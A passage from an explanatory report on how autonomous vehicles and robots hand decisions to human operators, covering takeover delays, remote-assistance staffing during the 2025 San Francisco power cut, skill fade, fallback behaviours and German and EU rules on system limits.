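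A reassuring report, such as "very good confidence", can make an operator watch the robot less closely. That is partly the report's purpose, because watching less frees time for other work, but it is dangerous when the report is wrong.

Suppose an operator normally glances at the video every 10 seconds but, after a reassuring report, only once a minute. If trouble starts at a random moment and triggers no alarm, the average delay before the operator sees it rises from 5 seconds to 30. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel an average of 15 metres before the operator saw the problem, instead of 2.5.

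There is little direct evidence for this effect. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* describes a related effect, in which reliable automation makes operators complacent when they multitask. The 2022 grid experiment is the closest evidence on competence reports. Its participants gave the robot more control after a favourable report, even when the report was random. But the experiment only measured who drove and did not measure how carefully people watched, and each task was short.

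Operators can sometimes catch a bad report by watching what the robot does. Participants in the tests with the physical tunnel robot mainly decided when to step in by noticing that it had stopped, slowed down or returned to explored ground. Those signs help when a robot is stuck, but not when it is driving smoothly through the wrong building or past a person it has failed to recognise. A reassuring report does the most harm in those cases.

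One possible safeguard is to show the robot's record beside its forecast, for example that it succeeded on 31 of the last 40 tasks for which it reported "good confidence". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* proposes testing whether reliability estimates based on observed behaviour help users judge how far to trust an agent better than the agent's own statements do. The record would have to come from conditions similar to the robot's next task, because forty successful trips across open ground would make its confidence look well founded even when it was about to enter rubble.

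## What happens when the human cannot take over in time?

If the human cannot take over in time, the system must continue alone or switch to a fallback behavior, and sometimes neither is safe. A request for help protects the machine only if a capable person responds before the damage occurs. Reaction times and radio delays use up some of the available time, but an operator who is busy with another machine can cause a much longer delay.

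### How long a takeover takes

A remote takeover has seven steps, and the machine has to look after itself until the last one is complete:

1. The request travels to the control room.
2. It waits for a free operator.
3. The operator notices it.
4. The operator works out what is happening.
5. The operator decides what to do.
6. The operator answers or takes the controls.
7. The answer or command travels back.

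The clearest measurements come from drivers in partly automated cars, who skip the first two steps and the last. The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. In a virtual-reality experiment in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024), people who expected a request took an average of 2.63 seconds to respond. The researchers multiplied this by a standard factor of 1.35 to estimate 3.55 seconds for an unexpected request. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 49 metres in that time.

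A driver who has made a first control input may not yet understand the scene. Sester, Vollrath and Cheng (2021), in *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication*, cite studies in which drivers who had already taken control needed more time to perceive everything relevant around them. A remote operator probably needs even longer, because the driver can feel the car move and look around, while the operator may have been helping another car in a different city a moment earlier.

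Published response times for remote staff are vague. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, says its agents answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time they need to review the scene. The average could be this short even if a few waits were very long.

### What delay does to remote driving

Delay harms remote driving more than remote advice, because a driver has to correct the machine's movements continuously. The video shows where the car was, and the command arrives after the car has moved on. Suppose the car drifts left and the operator steers right. The video still shows the car drifting, so the operator steers further right, and the car swings too far when both corrections take effect. The operator can avoid this by moving the car a little and waiting to see the result. But if each movement lasts one second and the operator waits two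 seconds for the video, the car stands still two thirds of the time.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It adds that no research or federal standard has established a limit on delay for remote advice.

The Massachusetts senator had asked seven companies in February 2026 about their remote staff. The table combines their letters with the delays that his office collected:

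| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Advise | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | 300 from the car, 80 to the car |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
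| Waymo | Advise; in rare emergencies, move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | Advise and suggest a path | At worst 333 |

By Motional's figures, a picture and the response to it would spend 380 milliseconds in transit. In that time, a car would travel 1.7 metres at 10 mph and 5.3 metres at 50 kilometres per hour. Motional's staff can't drive the cars remotely, so the cars don't depend on that round trip. According to Tesla's letter, its staff can take control of a car to move it out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it, but only at 2 mph or less.

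The senator's office objects to Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines partly because their connection is slower. This objection seems weak when the agents only give advice, since the extra tenth of a second is small compared with the seconds an agent spends reading the scene. It would be much stronger if the agents drove the cars remotely.

### Why a few operators are enough until everyone needs one

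Companies can run large fleets with few remote staff because most vehicles need no help at any given moment. Suppose a fleet has 100 vehicles, each vehicle makes one request every two hours, and each request takes two minutes:

operators busy on average = 50 requests per hour × 2 minutes ÷ 60 minutes = 1.7

Two operators could do this work in principle, but requests come in clusters, and some take longer than others. The standard queueing formula for requests that arrive at random and vary widely in length gives these results:

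| Operators on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 | 30% | 27 seconds |
| 4 | 10% | 5 seconds |
| 5 | 3% | 1 second |

Five operators seem ample if the vehicles run into trouble independently, as the formula assumes. But a storm or a power cut affects them all at once. If such an event raises the rate to ten requests an hour per vehicle, the same calculation gives 1,000 × 2 ÷ 60 = 33 busy operators.

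With only five operators, most of the fleet stops. They can answer 150 requests an hour. Suppose each vehicle drives for six minutes between requests and waits for an answer each time. Then about 15 vehicles are moving at any moment, 5 are getting help and 80 are in the queue, where they wait for about half an hour. Making the operators a little faster hardly changes this. The company needs far more staff, far fewer requests or fewer vehicles on the road.

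Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. By November the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). If the number of agents had stayed the same, each would now cover 64. That could still be enough, because Waymo reports that its cars request help less often per mile as the software improves and resolve most requests themselves before an agent answers. Outsiders can't check whether it is enough, however, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in.

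### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Sometimes a car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood waiting at intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

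The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car counted as unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car then drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they were often competent to make the crossings they were asking about.

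People first suspected that the cars had lost contact with their helpers, since the power cut had also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith listed this among several possibilities, along with cars rejecting the advice they received and companies managing their queues badly. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have needed to free particular cars first. Waymo blames the backlog, which fits the timing, since signals had been dark for five hours before requests surged, but nobody outside the company has published the request logs.

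Waymo adopted the confirmation rule out of caution during its early operations. Unnecessary requests cause little delay when an agent answers within seconds, but they cause long waits when hundreds of cars send them at once. The cars had no instruction to request confirmation less often as the queue grew.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, and its product manager Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that cars there no longer need to request help, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This gives the cars more autonomy when human help is scarce, which is reasonable because information about the power cut also makes them more competent by explaining why a signal is dark. It won't help with an event that Waymo hasn't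 prepared for. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

According to its letter, Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, brings in more of them or takes robotaxis out of service. This protects the remaining vehicles if the company acts before requests for help start to queue. Once cars are waiting in the road, taking them out of service requires help from the same remote staff, who are all busy.

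### The operator's fading skill

Even an operator who answers at once may be out of practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes over routine work and leaves people the tasks designers couldn't automate. Operators therefore get little practice at ordinary control, but must take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Better automation reduces their practice further, so Bainbridge concluded that highly successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

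Newer studies partly support her. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly well despite little practice, but that they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. That study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop. Both results suggest that judgement, which remote advisers are there to provide, fades sooner than one might hope.

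Unlike Bainbridge's operators, robotaxi agents answer requests throughout their shifts, so they get plenty of practice at common questions but very little at rare ones. In an extreme case, by February 2026 nobody had used Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road outside of training.

Training can replace some of the missing experience. Waymo retests its agents every six months and trains them on recordings of real events, and May Mobility turns badly handled requests into simulations. These exercises prepare staff for situations that have already occurred.

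Even expert operators don't always help. Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of search-and-rescue robots working with and without expert human operators. The operators helped by sending robots to unexplored ground or past difficult terrain, but at other times their interventions were unnecessary or made things worse.

A case from Austin, Texas, shows how a prompt but wrong answer can be worse than none. According to preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. The car sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the agent answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were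 still extended, but nobody was hurt.

Neither a slow link nor an agent without a US driving licence seems likely to explain the mistake, though the senator's office suggests either as a possibility. The agent was in Michigan, so probably had a US licence, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove on, so an image a fraction of a second old would have shown them. The case also weakens the companies' assurance that their cars ignore unsafe advice, because this car had been behaving correctly until it requested help.

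### Missions beyond the reach of help

Some missions are too far away for a human to take over at all. When Curiosity's drill jammed, the rover was 334 million kilometres from Earth. A radio signal needed 18.6 minutes to cover that distance, and any reply needed as long again. At 4 centimetres per second, roughly a Mars rover's top speed, the rover could drive almost 90 metres between sending a message and receiving a reply.

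Engineers therefore send a Mars rover a plan to carry out on its own. On difficult ground they can prescribe each movement. Elsewhere they choose a destination and mark areas to avoid, and the rover maps the ground with its cameras and picks its own path. Vandi Verma and colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* in 2023 that NASA's Perseverance rover had used its self-driving software for 88% of the 17.7 kilometres it covered in its first Martian year. If the rover finds no safe path or its wheels slip too much, it stops and waits for the next plan. Waiting is usually safe on Mars because there is no traffic and the ground rarely changes overnight.

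An underwater vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, because radio waves fade within metres in seawater. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so from a depth of 3 kilometres, a message and its reply take at least 4 seconds. That is quick enough for some decisions, but sound carries too little data for the live video an operator would need to steer. The operator can often send only a short command, such as an order to abandon the dive.

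These vehicles can't count on repairs either. In Plattform Lernende Systeme's interview, Beyerer points out that people can rarely maintain machines in such places, so the machines have to cope with the failure of their own parts. When a vehicle detects a deficit, it has three options that need no human:

- *A safe fallback*: an underwater vehicle drops a weight and floats to the surface.
- *A simpler goal*: a vehicle whose sonar has failed gives up mapping the seabed but keeps measuring temperature on its way back.
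- *Waiting*: a rover stays where it is until a dust storm has passed or new instructions arrive.

Switching to a simpler goal is easy to overlook because people tend to think a mission either continues or stops. It requires somebody to rank the goals before departure and work out which abilities each one needs. For example, the rescue robot's team could decide that if the robot loses its link and can't climb the stairs, it should search the ground floor and then return.

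### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a safe fallback only if the machine can stop somewhere safe and doesn't have to stay there too long. An aircraft in flight can't stop. An underwater vehicle that floats up beneath an ice shelf gets trapped against the ice. A rescue robot that halts in a narrow corridor may block the only way out for the people it has found.

Several companies plan for vehicles losing contact with staff. Aurora (2026) writes that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can also look for a place to pull over if they lose their connection. During the power cut, though, the cars created a hazard by waiting at intersections for an answer. Smith distinguishes a car that reaches a safe state from one that simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't.

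The waiting cars also got in the way of the emergency services. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The agency also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this must be the number of stops, since only 829 of the cars were in the area. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

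A stop that is harmless when one vehicle makes it can be harmful when a whole fleet does. Each car at a dark signal was following a cautious rule, and a single car waiting for two minutes would only have annoyed a few drivers. Designers who test the fallback on one vehicle at a time won't find this problem.

Waiting also uses energy. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idling in the city's holiday traffic in July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours. Once their batteries were flat, no remote agent could have helped them drive away. A waiting machine therefore needs a deadline that leaves it enough charge to reach a better place.

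### Comparing the machine with the help it can get

Before it hands over a decision, a system should compare its own chance of success with the chance that asking will turn out well:

chance of a good result from asking = t × h + (1 − t) × f

Here t is the chance that an answer arrives in time, h is the chance that the human's answer leads to a good result, and f is the chance that the fallback does if no answer comes. Here are three invented cases:

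| Situation | Alone | t | h | f | Asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at a dark signal, normal evening | 90% | 95% | 98% | 70% | 97% | Ask |
| Same car, city-wide power cut | 90% | 20% | 98% | 70% | 76% | Go on alone |
| Rover at a patch of loose sand | 95% | 0% | – | 99% | 99% | Stop and wait |

The car and the agent are equally skilled in the first two rows, and only the queue differs. The rover has no chance of a timely answer, but stopping is so safe that it should still stop. The 2021 German white paper treats a poor link as an exception to its rule that a deficit leads to more human intervention. This calculation needs no such exception, because a slow link, a long queue and a tired operator all reduce t or h.

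These percentages don't account for how much harm each bad result does. A car that wrongly enters an intersection may kill someone, while one that waits too long usually causes a traffic jam, so the car in the second row might do better to pull over than to cross. The calculation also doesn't cover whether the machine has permission to act. If a human has to decide and the machine can't reach them, it can only use its fallback.

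Some of these numbers are easy to obtain. A control room can send its current waiting time to every vehicle, and each vehicle can measure the delay on its own link. The operator's chance of being right is harder to estimate, particularly for rare events. A system can also make a timely answer more likely by asking earlier. The rescue robot can measure its radio signal as it drives, so it can ask at the foot of the stairs, where an answer takes seconds, instead of on the second floor, where none may arrive.

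## What do laws and safety standards require?

Laws and safety standards mostly require a learning system to stay within conditions that an authority or manufacturer has set in advance, and to let a human stop it. Some also require it to reach a safe state by itself when it leaves those conditions. Few require it to assess whether it can do its current task. German road law comes closest, because it covers whether a system is allowed to act as well as whether it is able to.

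### The rules and their status

In early December 2026, the main rules were these:

- *Driverless cars in Germany.* The Road Traffic Act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), has allowed driverless cars in approved areas since 2021. The technical details are in an ordinance, Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). A 2026 amendment also admits cars with an EU type approval but leaves the duty to recognise limits unchanged.
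- *Remote driving in Germany.* A separate ordinance, Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025), covers cars that a person steers from outside. It took effect on 1 December 2025 and runs for five years, according to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*.
- *Driverless vehicles internationally.* A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. One text is UN Regulation No. 185. Countries have six months to object to it, so it was not yet in force. The other, a Global Technical Regulation, takes effect only through each country's own rules, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.
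- *The EU AI Act.* Its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Road vehicles and aircraft stay largely under their own laws.
- *The EU Machinery Regulation.* This 2023 law applies from 20 January 2027.
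- *Aviation.* The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024. It is not binding.

Even the oldest of these rules have rarely been used. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), an overview by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), reports that manufacturers had not introduced driverless cars in significant numbers.

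### Must the system recognise its limits?

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a driverless car to recognise its "system limits". The Act lists these separately from technical faults and the edge of the approved area, so the term must cover more than those two. But the Act's section on driverless cars doesn't define the term or specify how reliably the car must detect these limits. A manufacturer could read the term narrowly, as the speeds and weather listed in the manual, or broadly enough to include a junction that the software can't interpret.

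The ordinance is more specific about equipment. The car must continuously monitor whether the equipment it needs for driving works. If bad weather or ageing weakens its sensors, it must compensate for the added risk, for instance by slowing down in fog. This is competence analysis of the machine's condition, and it doesn't clearly cover a learned model that misreads a sharp image from a working camera.

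For that kind of failure, the ordinance relies mainly on work done before approval. Manufacturers can follow two industry standards, ISO 26262 for hazards from faults and ISO 21448 for hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. The manufacturer must identify dangerous scenarios and test each one, at least in simulation, with at least three combinations of settings. Three combinations can't cover much. For example, testing the system with a pedestrian at three walking speeds doesn't show how it would respond to the same pedestrian at dusk in the rain.

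The UN texts also put most of the burden on the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The manufacturer must also write a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system can perform the whole driving task safely, and must monitor and report on its vehicles after release. Under UN guidelines from 2024, on which the new texts build, the vehicle itself should recognise the limits of its operating conditions and respond when it no longer meets them. A safety case showing that a type of car is generally safe in a city can't establish that one particular car can handle the street in front of it.

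EASA's guidance goes further. It calls for the software to monitor whether its inputs lie within the operating conditions, whether its outputs stay within set performance limits, and whether its confidence is high enough. The input check covers the distribution of inputs as well as their range. For example, if a landing system's training data include heavy rain and darkness but hardly ever together, heavy rain at night is within range on each measure but still unfamiliar. Of all these rules, the confidence check comes closest to assessing competence.

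The EU AI Act does not generally require a system to assess its own competence. A high-risk system must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose and perform consistently throughout its life, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. Humans are responsible for detecting anomalies, and the provider must enable them to understand the system's capacities and limits. The 2021 German white paper instead has the robot perform the check.

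### What must it do at a limit?

In Germany, a driverless car that reaches a limit must put itself in a *minimal-risk state* by stopping in the safest place it can and switching on its hazard lights. If the cause is a defect, the car may drive there only at walking pace after braking.

The Act has a separate procedure for a car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the car can get around it only by crossing a solid white line. Even if the manoeuvre is very likely to succeed, the car must stop, propose it and send enough data for a human to decide whether to approve it.

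If the car can't manage for some other reason, a human may specify a manoeuvre for it. The car has to ask early enough for the human to respond.

A car that loses its radio link must also stop, however well it is driving. This rule is easy to test, but it could be harmful in a city-wide power cut that takes down the mobile network. Every affected car would have to stop, even those that could have driven out of the way. Authorities may not catch this problem when they assess whether an area is suitable, because they disregard unforeseeable circumstances, such as force majeure. If a stopped car endangers traffic, it must leave the road immediately, which would be hard to arrange for hundreds of cars at once.

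Restarting requires more evidence than stopping. The responsible human must first investigate what caused the stop and whether it was necessary. After a defect, a human has to drive the car until someone repairs it. The car can therefore lower its own autonomy but can't restore it on its own judgement.

### Who must be able to intervene?

German law calls the person responsible for a driverless car its *Technical Supervision*. This person can switch off autonomous driving and approve manoeuvres, but doesn't have to watch the car all the time. Passengers can also switch off autonomous driving.

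The ordinance requires the supervisor to have a degree or technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, training from the manufacturer and the right class of driving licence. Assistants need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. They must train at least once a year and pass a practical test with simulated malfunctions, which should slow the loss of skill that comes from rarely having to intervene.

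The car must also check the manoeuvres that the supervisor specifies, and refuse any that would endanger people. This protects against human mistakes only if the car's own perception is right and the car acts on it. In the Austin school bus case, the car followed a remote agent's wrong answer.

Technical Supervision advises and approves but doesn't steer the car from a control room. Under the same ordinance, a person outside the car may drive it only at walking pace and from no more than 6 metres away. Teleoperation over longer distances falls under the remote-driving ordinance, under which the remote person is legally the car's driver. The driver and the equipment must be in Germany. The driver must be at least 21, have held a licence for three years, and have trained in subjects such as signal delay and handing control back and forth.

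The ordinance expresses delay as the distance the car travels without control. This is more useful than time, because the same delay matters much less at walking pace.

The ordinance also requires the car's owner to have enough qualified remote drivers and to commission an independent study of the effects on traffic and on these drivers. The final report, due 36 months after registration, may provide the field evidence on teleoperation that research has mostly lacked.

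The white paper described a continuous range from full autonomy to teleoperation, but German road law covers that range with two sets of rules. The remote-driving ordinance does not change the rules on driverless cars, so a car that switches between the two modes would apparently have to satisfy both sets of rules.

The EU AI Act requires that humans can override the output of a high-risk system and stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the Act, these overseers must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness alone may not prevent this bias. In the Colorado grid experiment, participants tended to follow confidence reports even when the reports were random.

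A rescue robot sold in the EU would probably fall under the Machinery Regulation. Where an autonomous mobile machine needs a supervisor, that person must receive warnings of dangerous situations and be able to stop the machine or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate while this supervision is inactive. On a strict reading, a robot that loses its link under several floors of concrete would have to stop there. The white paper instead recommends keeping autonomy high when the link is poor, if that gives the better result.

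### Systems that keep learning

A system that changes through learning may no longer be the one that an authority approved. The rules deal with this in different ways:

| Rule | How it treats changes after approval |
|---|---|
| German ordinance on driverless cars | The authority must approve any change to the car before use |
| EU AI Act | Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment need no new one |
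| EU Machinery Regulation | Learning must not alter settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard |
| EASA guidance | Learning during operation is outside its scope |

The German rule is the strictest. A car that adjusted its own driving software every day would need constant approvals, so in practice the rule favours training before release. The AI Act is more flexible, but it depends on the provider predicting how the system will change. Beyerer doubts that anyone can make such predictions for a machine that works alone for months or years.

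The AI Act's clause on continued learning concerns feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become part of its later training data. The clause doesn't mention catastrophic forgetting, though the Act's general duty to perform consistently should cover it.

The Machinery Regulation uses a fixed boundary instead. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that changes through learning, must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. For example, a robot arm could learn a better grip but not to reach over its safety fence. An independent body must also assess safety components with such behaviour.

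### Fixed operating conditions or assessed competence

Most of these rules thus depend on whether the system is inside a boundary that people drew beforehand. Competence analysis asks whether it can and may do this task now. The two can disagree about what a driverless car should do:

| | Car can handle the situation | Car can't handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the approved conditions | Drives on, correctly | May drive on and fail |
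| Outside them | Stops unnecessarily | Stops, correctly |

The best argument for the fixed boundary is that it gives a test result a definite meaning. If a car completes 3,000 randomly chosen trips in its approved area without a failure, its failure rate there is below about 1 in 1,000 trips, with 95% confidence. A car with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure. The calculation works only if future trips resemble the tested ones, and the boundary defines which trips the result covers.

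A boundary is also easier to enforce. Police and insurers can check afterwards whether a car was in its approved district, but a forecast of 93% success would be much harder to check. A simple separate program can also enforce the boundary, as in runtime assurance, without relying on the learned system's confidence.

But a car could pass the same test and still be incompetent in some places. Suppose 1% of trips go through an underpass that sometimes floods, and the car fails on 10% of those trips. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.10, or 1 in 1,000, which is about the limit that the clean record established.

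The authority could exclude the underpass if it knew about the problem. But it can't do this for every combination of circumstances, since just 20 conditions with two possible values each give more than a million. Some losses of competence, such as a skill erased by retraining, don't correspond to any place or weather.

Boundaries also cause unnecessary stops. A car must stop at the edge of its approved district even if the next street is identical. The boundary is a reasonable limit on where the car has permission to drive, but it isn't evidence about the car's ability.

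A system with a fixed boundary still needs to assess itself. A car can check its position against a map fairly easily, but to apply a rule such as "no heavy fog" it has to measure the fog. If its camera software mistakes fog for a pale sky, the car will wrongly classify its conditions as within the boundary.

A fixed boundary and competence analysis work better together. The boundary would set the outer limit, and within it competence analysis could make the car slow down, ask for help or stop. Only an authority could widen the boundary, using test results and records from the road. German law already allows much of this, since it combines an approved area with self-monitoring and a duty to recognise limits.

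The ordinance lacks a measure of how well the car recognises those limits. Its numerical pass marks concern only driving, such as avoiding collisions and keeping a safe distance. Testers could measure recognition directly, because the ordinance lets them create artificial faults and take the car outside its intended area. If the car recognised all of 100 randomly chosen faults, its miss rate for faults of that kind would be below about 3%, again with 95% confidence.
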